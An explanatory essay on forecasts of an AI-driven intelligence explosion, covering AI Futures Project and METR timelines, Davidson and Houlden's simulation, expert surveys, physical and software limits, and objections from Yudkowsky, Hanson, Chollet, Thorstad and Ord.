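The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, now expects AI to be able to do all AI research in 2027. Other forecasts range from 2028 to the early 2030s. Davidson and Houlden's 2025 simulation gives about a 60% chance that, once AI can do this, software alone would compress at least three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress at least ten.

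The chance of an explosion starting by a given date is the chance of full automation by then multiplied by the chance that automation leads to rapid progress. People who agree about the date can therefore still disagree about whether an explosion is likely. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. If that counts as full automation, and if Davidson and Houlden's figures hold whenever it arrives, there is a 36% chance that automation arrives by then and leads to three years of progress in one year, and a 12% chance that it arrives by then and leads to ten.

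### From 2027 to 2034 and back

In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. They thought this was plausible, but their median forecasts were later. By January 2026 they had moved their forecasts back further. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that their new model forecast autonomous coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo's own estimate was "around 2030".

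Then the dates moved earlier again. The group's main milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August it moved to November 2027, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported along with their ranges:

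| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates assume that companies go as fast as they technically can. The three forecasters use the same model and have seen the same evidence, but their 90% dates are forty years apart. At the time, they judged that the world was moving 70–90% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario.

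Three months later, after METR's report on Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) concluded that AI was already speeding up research by an amount the scenario had not predicted for another five months. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. This milestone is harder than the automated coder and is reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median for it had been about 2030. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

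### What the November forecast depends on

Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. Their August forecasts put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4%, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, which was the most aggressive.

They then made new forecasts in several ways. Lifland and colleagues get these dates for the superhuman researcher:

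- July or September 2027, if AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent rate
- late 2027, from Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does
- July or December 2027, from the growing benefit of each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index
- mid-2028, from the productivity gains that Anthropic staff report
- February 2027, from their full model, using only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026.

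Most of these methods use data from one company over roughly one year, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The February date is the weakest. If a model gave an event less than a 4% chance and the event happened, the world may be on one of the model's fastest paths, or the model may be wrong. Keeping only the fast simulations assumes the first explanation. Lifland and colleagues also looked for errors in the model but reached no strong conclusions, and their date moves later if they also require the speed-up to have been only 1.2 in May.

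The forecast also depends heavily on a redacted report. METR considers it possible that Anthropic's pace rose only 1.3-fold. If so, and if AI still accounted for 80% of the rise, AI would be speeding up progress only about 1.2-fold, and much of the reason for the new dates would disappear.

Others who take the report seriously have been more cautious. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks anyone who moved their dates by years because of one report should have moved them months earlier. He is probably right, which suggests the next report could also move people's dates a long way, in either direction.

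### Where a straight line can break

Chan and colleagues use a simpler method, extending the trend in the length of task that AI can complete. That length used to double about every seven months, and since 2024 it has doubled about every three. They find that if the recent trend continues, by mid-2028 AI would complete projects that take a person several months.

METR's newest figures give a similar date. A six-month project takes about 1,000 working hours, and the best public models reached a time horizon of 27 hours in November 2026, so the horizon has to double 5.2 times. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about 19 months, until June 2028. If doublings took seven months again, it would take until the end of 2029.

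Slower growth in computing power could slow the trend. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, note that time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, spending on compute also drives software progress, so the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of compute. If compute had been growing fourfold a year and slowed to twofold, each doubling of the time horizon would take twice as long. When they apply the model to OpenAI's projections of its future compute, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than it would if the past trend continued.

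The delay is large, but the model assumes that software alone can't drive an explosion, so its result isn't evidence against a software-driven one. It shows how late the milestone could be if the software loop stays weak. The steady relationship also looks less secure than it did in 2025, because AI systems later improved for about a year without much growth in training compute.

The trend could also continue without meaning what forecasters think it does. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers, while real research is much messier. It cites internal data from OpenAI and Google. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could do with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than either AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend predicts. This is the most direct evidence against the early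 dates, because it measures the work that AI would have to take over. But it covers only four months at one company, and METR's finding that Anthropic sped up also comes from inside a company.

Nobody knows what time horizon would be long enough to replace human researchers either. Lifland and colleagues doubt that any finite value corresponds exactly to an automated coder, and in August they began to favour a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's inputs for the simplest version were a present speed-up of 2, a speed-up of 20 for the automated coder, and five months for the excess over 1 to double. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, so:

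**log₂(19 ÷ 1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months**

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. If the excess doubles every 3.5 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggest after correcting for one unusually strong model, the date is November 2027. If the current speed-up is only 1.2, the top of the range in a February 2026 METR study, the date is May 2029. METR thought that study's estimates were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

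Sceptics also expect the last parts of research to be the hardest. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* quotes Malcolm Murray, an expert on AI risk management, who said in January 2026 that many people had moved their forecasts later after seeing how uneven AI's performance is. He also cited the enormous inertia of the real world, which would slow AI's effects on society more than it would slow research inside an AI company. Uneven performance, however, could directly delay full automation, since people must stay involved as long as there is one essential task AI can't do. A deliberately simple METR model from early 2026, summarised by Longterm Wiki, put 99% automation of AI research at around 2032.

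### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden start at the moment when AI can do all AI research, whenever that is, and keep the hardware fixed. Their model has three main inputs:

- the initial speed-up, meaning how much faster software progress becomes at that moment, from 2 to 32 times
- the returns to research effort, r, from 0.4 to 3.6
- how far software can still improve before it reaches its limits, from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

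Each run draws a value for every input from its range. Software then improves at its new pace, and the improvement feeds back into research effort. Returns worsen as software approaches its limit, so progress eventually slows in every run. After many thousands of runs, Davidson and Houlden count how many produced three or ten years of progress in one year.

Here a year of progress means the combined progress from software and hardware in a year at the recent pace. Effective compute has been growing roughly tenfold a year, so software alone has to improve a thousandfold to match three years and ten-billion-fold to match ten. The second probability is so much lower because a run can't produce ten years of progress if its limit is less than ten orders of magnitude away, however fast it starts.

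A simplified version of the calculation illustrates which input matters most. Suppose software efficiency tripled every year before automation, λ is 0.3, and the limits are too far away to matter. The table shows how long software would take to improve a thousandfold.

| Initial speed-up | r = 0.4 | r = 1.2 | r = 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 19 years | 33 months | 21 months |
| 8 times | 56 months | 8 months | 5 months |
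| 32 times | 14 months | 2 months | 1.3 months |

If r is above 1, the initial speed-up matters far more than the value of r. Tripling r from 1.2 to 3.6 cuts the time by about a third, while raising the speed-up from 2 to 8 cuts it by three-quarters. With a speed-up of 32, even an r of 0.4 gives almost three years of progress in one year. For ten years of progress, r matters more, because small changes in the pace have longer to build up. At a speed-up of 8, ten years of progress takes 19 months if r is 1.2 and 7 months if r is 3.6.

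The initial speed-up is at least as uncertain as r, which much of the debate is about. It depends partly on whether the need to run experiments slows research. American manufacturing data imply a ceiling on the speed-up of just under sixfold, which is below the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range.

The limits on software are the most speculative input. Davidson estimated them largely by asking people how far efficiency could improve, and some readers objected that his range was much too narrow. A wider range would make both an enormous explosion and one that stops early more likely.

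### A century of research in ten months

The forecast behind AI 2027 is for a much faster explosion. Kokotajlo and colleagues divided the path from a superhuman coder to superintelligence into three steps. For each step, they estimated how long human researchers would need without AI's help, and how much AI would speed up the work at the start and end of the step.

| Step | Time for human researchers alone | AI speed-up during the step | Resulting time |
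|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | 5 months |
| To an AI researcher far better than any person | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 4 months |
| To superintelligence in every field | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 2 months |

The last column assumes the speed-up grows by a constant percentage during each step. The three steps add up to a little over ten months, so the scenario can go from automated coding in March 2027 to superintelligence by the end of the year.

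This pace depends almost entirely on the speed-up continuing to grow. If it stopped at 25, the last two steps would take more than four and a half years instead of about five months. No one has evidence for speed-ups in the hundreds, and the estimates of 19 and 95 years are guesses about research nobody has done. Long training runs would also slow progress. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues changed their current model so that a developer has to train a new system before benefiting from better software, which made very fast explosions less likely in the model.

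AI 2027's estimates are hard to compare with Davidson and Houlden's because they are in years of unaided human research, while Davidson and Houlden's are in years of recent progress, which also included rapid growth in compute. Still, the pace AI 2027 describes is near the fast end of what Davidson and Houlden consider possible.

### Eight experts and ten superforecasters

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI, and ten superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions). Both groups estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

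The deadline lowers these numbers, so they are weaker evidence against a fast explosion than they seem. The last period that counts covers 2027 and 2028. If progress in 2027 matched the old pace, 2028 alone would need five years' worth of progress at that pace. An explosion that began in late 2028 would probably not count, and neither would one in 2030. Davidson and Houlden's 60% estimate has no deadline and assumes full automation, so 20% and 60% could both be right.

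METR also asked what would change the forecasts. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters would raise their estimate to 18%, but the experts would raise theirs only from 20% to 20.5%. If a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more doubtful. Good scores on day-long research tasks would have changed either group's forecasts little, because many of them already expected AI to achieve such scores by 2027.

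The groups disagreed much more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even when both groups assumed a tenfold acceleration. The superforecasters mainly cited physical and technical barriers and the likelihood that people would intervene. A fast explosion in AI research would not refute those reasons, because a laboratory could make years of progress in months while power stations still took years to build.

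The medians could easily shift, because they come from 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude. They also date from August 2025, before most of the evidence that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The responses are now useful mainly because people who doubted an explosion named a result that would make them take it more seriously, and AI may soon attempt month-long projects.

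### Dates for the other routes

Hardly anyone publishes forecasts for the other routes, so most of their dates are rough inferences from how long the slowest step takes. The table gives the earliest plausible start date for each feedback loop. A loop starts when improved minds begin to produce the next improvement with little outside help.

| Route | Earliest start | Time per turn | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
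| AI software | 2027 to the early 2030s | About three months for a new model, less for post-training | Diminishing returns and compute for experiments |
| Groups of AI agents | The same, since they need capable members | Days to months | Coordination, and shared mistakes |
| Chip technology | After AI software | Many months | Making and installing new equipment |
| Chip production | After capable robots | Years | Building factories and their supply chains |
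| Embryo selection | About 2051, when children conceived now turn 25 | About 25 years | Childhood, and small gains per generation |
| Iterated selection or heavy editing | The 2060s | About 25 years | Mature eggs from stem cells, then childhood |
| Enhancing adults | Unknown, as no treatment works yet | Several years | Reaching the brain safely, and clinical trials |
| Brain emulation | Late 2040s, on an optimistic estimate | Months or less once it works | Measuring how neurons behave and learn |
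| Brain implants | Unknown, as no implant has made anyone better at research | Several years | The speed of thought itself |

The genetic routes and emulation could come first only if AI took several decades longer than most forecasters now expect. That is unlikely but conceivable. In August 2026, Lifland gave a 10% chance that even the automated coder would arrive after October 2070, by which time a child conceived through embryo selection today would be in their forties. His November forecast implies a lower chance of such a delay, unless governments or companies decide to stop AI development.

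## Where would growth level off?

Everyone in this debate expects growth to stop somewhere. Forethought estimates that software could become about a trillion times as efficient before reaching physical limits, and that better and more plentiful chips could multiply computing power another hundred billion times. Growth would probably slow well before those limits, but no one can tell from present data at what level.

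### Why early growth hides the ceiling

A quantity that grows quickly and then levels off traces an S-shaped curve. The simplest version is logistic growth:

**dA/dt = k × A × (1 − A/K)**

K is the ceiling, and k is the growth rate when A is far below K. In that range, the bracket is almost 1 and growth looks exponential. The growth rate has fallen by a tenth when A reaches a tenth of K, and by half when A reaches half of K.

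The table shows a quantity that starts at 1 and at first doubles every year.

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1 million | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 970 | 31,700 | 32,768 |
| 20 | 999 | 512,000 | 1.05 million |

After five years the first two curves differ by only 3%, although one has a ceiling a thousand times as high as the other's. Anson Ho's estimate of yearly software progress ranges from a factor of 2 to 50, so a 3% difference would be too small to detect.

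Accelerating growth gives even less warning. In the 17-month example, the ninth doubling of software quality takes half a month. If the doublings kept getting shorter at the same rate, the next three would take less than a month in total, enough to go from 10% of a ceiling to 80%.

Thorstad gives world population as a cautionary example. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026. It is now a little over 8 billion and growing by less than 1% a year. A slowdown can also mislead forecasters, because a new method can raise the limit on growth, as the transformer did for language models.

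### A trillionfold gain in software

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses human learning to estimate how much AI software could improve. A human brain does roughly 10^24 calculations over thirty years of learning, or about 10^15 a second. Forethought assumes that training the first AI to match top human experts will take 10^29 calculations. That is 100,000 times as many as a person needs to reach the same level, so software could become more efficient by at least that factor.

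The brain is probably not the limit either. People spend little of their lives on focused study, and their brains could learn from far more data than they receive. Evolution was limited to living cells and found the brain's design by blind search. Davidson and Houlden guess that improving on all this could add 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, which would bring the total to 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12. An essay by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, also from Forethought, gives about 13 in its summary but 12 in its tables.

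The step beyond the brain is the weakest in the calculation, because it depends largely on guesses. For example, Davidson and Houlden estimate a factor of 3 to 300 for better data, but no known law of physics rules out a factor of 3 million.

The first step is also shaky. Estimates of the brain's computing speed vary by a factor of a hundred in either direction. The result also depends on how inefficient AI is when the explosion begins. If the first AI able to automate research took only 10^27 calculations to train, it would already be a hundred times closer to human efficiency, and the total room for improvement would shrink from 12 orders of magnitude to 10.

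Even half the estimated room for growth would be six orders of magnitude of effective compute. Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so that would still equal six years of recent progress. If an explosion begins, the ceiling mainly affects how far it goes.

A higher ceiling also gives progress more time to accelerate, which raises its top speed. Forethought thinks effective compute could conceivably double every day or so, about a hundred times as fast as now, partly because developers can build and test some post-training improvements within a day. At one doubling a day, software progress would cover all 12 orders of magnitude in 40 days. The one-day doubling time is a guess about what physics allows, and long training runs would probably make actual progress much slower.

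### Heat and sunlight

The limit for chip technology comes from thermodynamics. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit. At room temperature, one joule can pay for at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures. A calculation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one loses at least 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps:

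**3 × 10^20 ÷ 10 = 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule**

Today's chips achieve about 10^13, so they could become about 3 million times as efficient, a gain of 6.5 orders of magnitude. Forethought rounds this down to 6. Epoch AI finds that current chip technology could improve only 200-fold, so most of the gain would require a kind of computer that nobody has built.

Ten erasures per calculation also looks too low for ordinary circuits. A standard circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers has several hundred logic gates, most of which discard information. Counting those losses would lower the estimated limit by one or two orders of magnitude. But Landauer's limit applies only to operations that erase information, so reversible computers, which avoid erasing it, could in principle exceed the limit.

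Forethought estimates the limit on chip production from how much energy AI could use. In early 2025, AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and that share could perhaps rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would multiply AI's energy use by 300,000, or about five orders of magnitude. Capturing the Sun's entire output from space would add another nine orders of magnitude.

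| Source of growth | Room, in orders of magnitude | Reference point | Most doubtful assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 (range 9 to 15) | Computation in a lifetime of human learning | How far learning can improve on the brain's |
| Chip technology | 6 | Landauer's limit | Only ten erasures per calculation |
| Chip production on Earth | 5 | Sunlight reaching the Earth | That people would give up so much of it |
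| Chip production in space | 9 more | The Sun's total output | That anyone could build the collectors |

The total is 23 orders of magnitude on Earth and 32 with space. The figure for production on Earth is a physical limit that no society is likely to approach. Using 3,000 times as much energy as today would take about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet. Because solar panels convert only part of the sunlight they receive, they would have to cover nearly all of Earth's surface, including the oceans. Covering 1% as much land and sea would reduce the figure by two orders of magnitude.

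### Would more intelligence keep paying off?

A huge increase in effective compute might add little ability. Genewein and colleagues describe a mathematical upper bound called universal AI, an idealised agent that does at least as well as any other on average across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. No computer can run it exactly, and programs that approximate it by brute force need very rapidly growing amounts of compute even to improve steadily.

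In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, considers what would happen if all intelligence had logarithmic returns. If w units of work on improving an AI yield a gain of log(w), then 1,000 units yield 6.908, using natural logarithms. Adding that gain to the original 1,000 units and trying again raises the gain only to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. Yudkowsky calls this an "intelligence fizzle".

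His main evidence against it is human evolution. The step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* each took roughly two million years. If each gain in intelligence took far more effort than the last, the second step should have taken much longer. He adds that people invented farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. AI could use its gains to make those kinds of changes to itself, so he expects it to progress much faster than people have.

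Yudkowsky admits that this summary of evolution is greatly oversimplified. Time is a poor measure of effort, since selection for intelligence may have been stronger in the later period. Brain volume rose by roughly the same amount in both steps, from about 450 to 900 to 1,350 cubic centimetres, so the percentage gain halved. Much of what separates modern people from *Homo erectus* is also accumulated culture, which depends on a bigger brain but is not part of it. The evidence still counts against a steep rise in difficulty just below the human level, but we can infer little from it about the difficulty above that level, where an explosion would take place.

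### One AI against a whole economy

Yudkowsky attributes a rival view to Robin Hanson but notes that Hanson had not confirmed the description. On this view, the world economy already consists of intelligent agents who reinvest their discoveries, and it has grown at a roughly steady exponential rate for decades. Replacing some of those agents with machines would gradually raise the growth rate. No single AI would matter much, because progress in computer science comes from many people who each contribute a little.

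The history of AI supports this only partly. Genewein and colleagues say that gains in algorithmic efficiency come largely from many small changes, but Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain in language models to two changes.

Copying also weakens the comparison between one AI and a whole economy. Chan and colleagues estimate that a company's chips could run 20 million expert researchers, who could make a very large number of small contributions inside that company. Hanson's argument is stronger for things a company can't produce internally, such as new chip factories and data from other industries. His argument makes a sudden takeover of all technological progress by one AI less likely, but it doesn't rule out very fast growth. Hanson himself thought that brain emulations could make the economy double every month.

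### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. One of his reasons was the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems. He concluded that general intelligence doesn't exist and that every mind is specialised. An octopus's mind is specialised for the life of an octopus, and a human brain placed in an octopus's body might not survive for long.

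The reply in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which Yudkowsky wrote, is that the real world contains only a small, orderly part of all possible problems. Consider two ways of predicting a biased coin. One always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for one particular coin. The other is Laplace's rule:

**chance of heads = (heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2)**

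After 730 heads in 1,000 flips, Laplace's rule also gives 73%. After 70 heads in 1,000 flips, it gives about 7%, while the fixed rule still gives 73%. Neither rule can beat chance over every possible sequence of flips, but Laplace's is clearly more general in a world where coins keep their biases. People are even more general, because they would also notice a coin that alternated between heads and tails. This reply defeats the argument from the theorem.

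Chollet's other argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that a brain needs a culture as well as good design, because children who grow up without human contact don't develop normal human abilities. MIRI answers that there was never selection pressure for a brain that could manage without culture, since children nearly always grew up among other people. Its best counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go in three days without studying human games and became far better than any person. But AlphaGo Zero could practice in a perfect simulation of Go, and nobody can build one of a cell or an economy.

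In an AI Podcast interview, François Chollet accepts that recursive self-improvement is real and that research can speed up. He expects no explosion because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. In that form, his objection depends on how fast people and AI can remove each bottleneck, which researchers can measure, so it no longer shows that an explosion is impossible.

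### Thorstad's demand for evidence

Thorstad argues that defenders of an intelligence explosion predict something so unusual that they need very strong evidence, and that they haven't supplied it. He doesn't claim that an explosion is impossible. The explosion he doubts is a long period of accelerating growth that ends with machines as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. Bostrom once modelled such growth with a curve that doubles in 7.5 months, rises a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

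Thorstad gives four further reasons for doubt: ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, physical resources run short, and intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it. He notes that an inflation-adjusted billion dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Returns to research have been worse in drugs than in chips, where r was about 5, so chips can't serve as a model for every field.

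His most distinctive argument is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but it would be odd to say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in compute brought at best linear gains.

Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic. Each 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so progress that is linear in rating points is exponential in odds. An explosion requires each gain to speed up research enough to produce the next one, and a linear rise in test scores can do that. If each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes research 9% more productive, then doubling software efficiency, which adds 4.5 points, makes research almost 50% more productive.

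Even a distant ceiling on software gains is less impressive on the index, which rises with the logarithm of those gains. If the formula that Cunningham and colleagues use holds far beyond existing models, a trillionfold gain in software would add about 180 points (6.5 × ln 10^12), or roughly 13 years of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. It is unclear what 180 points would mean in practice.

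Thorstad also rejects Chalmers's evidence for proportional growth. Chalmers had observed that Alan Turing could invent a computer while an average person would invent nothing important, even though the difference in their design ability was fairly small. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been cleverer without being able to design a computer.

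Thorstad is right that nobody has shown growth would continue until machines surpass people by as much as people surpass mice. His argument is much weaker against the looser kind of explosion, in which years of progress happen in months. That requires acceleration over a few orders of magnitude. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled is the kind of evidence he asked for, though it covers a far smaller change.

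### Nearer plateaus

Ord lists several limits that growth could reach before the physical ones. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of Landauer's limit, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of its compute. Growth could also stall because of some weakness in the AI that started it. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels.

Missing knowledge could cause an early plateau in many practical skills. Ord mentions facts about particular situations, and abilities that people can't put into words, neither of which AI can learn well from text. Genewein and colleagues add that some experiments have to run in real time because no simulation is accurate enough. A study of whether a treatment prevents illness over ten years takes ten years, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the result.

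Greater intelligence would help researchers choose better experiments and learn more from each one, but it can't supply every missing fact. MIRI imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in 1517. That person could not have predicted that it would cool a house without knowing how a gas's temperature depends on its pressure. The example shows how much new knowledge can make possible. But people learned that relationship by experimenting with gases, and a genius in 1517 would probably have had to do the same.

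Other problems stay hard for any reasoner. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise extend a forecast by only about 20 days. Logic also sets limits, since no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

Limits based on computing time are less certain. Many arguments that certain problems are too hard for any computer relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard type of logic puzzle, grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Arguments that assumed the hypothesis therefore no longer give a reason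 to expect a plateau.

Many of these problems may still be hard in practice. If the time to solve a puzzle with n variables grew as 2^√n, which is slower than exponential, a puzzle with 10,000 variables could still take about 10^30 steps. No one knows whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, which is the P versus NP question. But these limits usually concern the worst case, and AI can often do well with approximate answers or on the easier cases that arise in practice.

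Some plateaus will exist only in the measurements. A benchmark score can't rise above 100%, so it flattens even if the systems keep improving. Ord points out that time horizons can mislead in the other direction. If an AI has the same small chance of failing in every hour of work, a 27-hour time horizon means it completes 97.5% of one-hour tasks, and a 270-hour horizon means it completes 99.7%. The time horizon grows tenfold while the success rate rises by about two percentage points. A system that never failed at these tasks would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still be unable to learn on the job or come up with an original idea.
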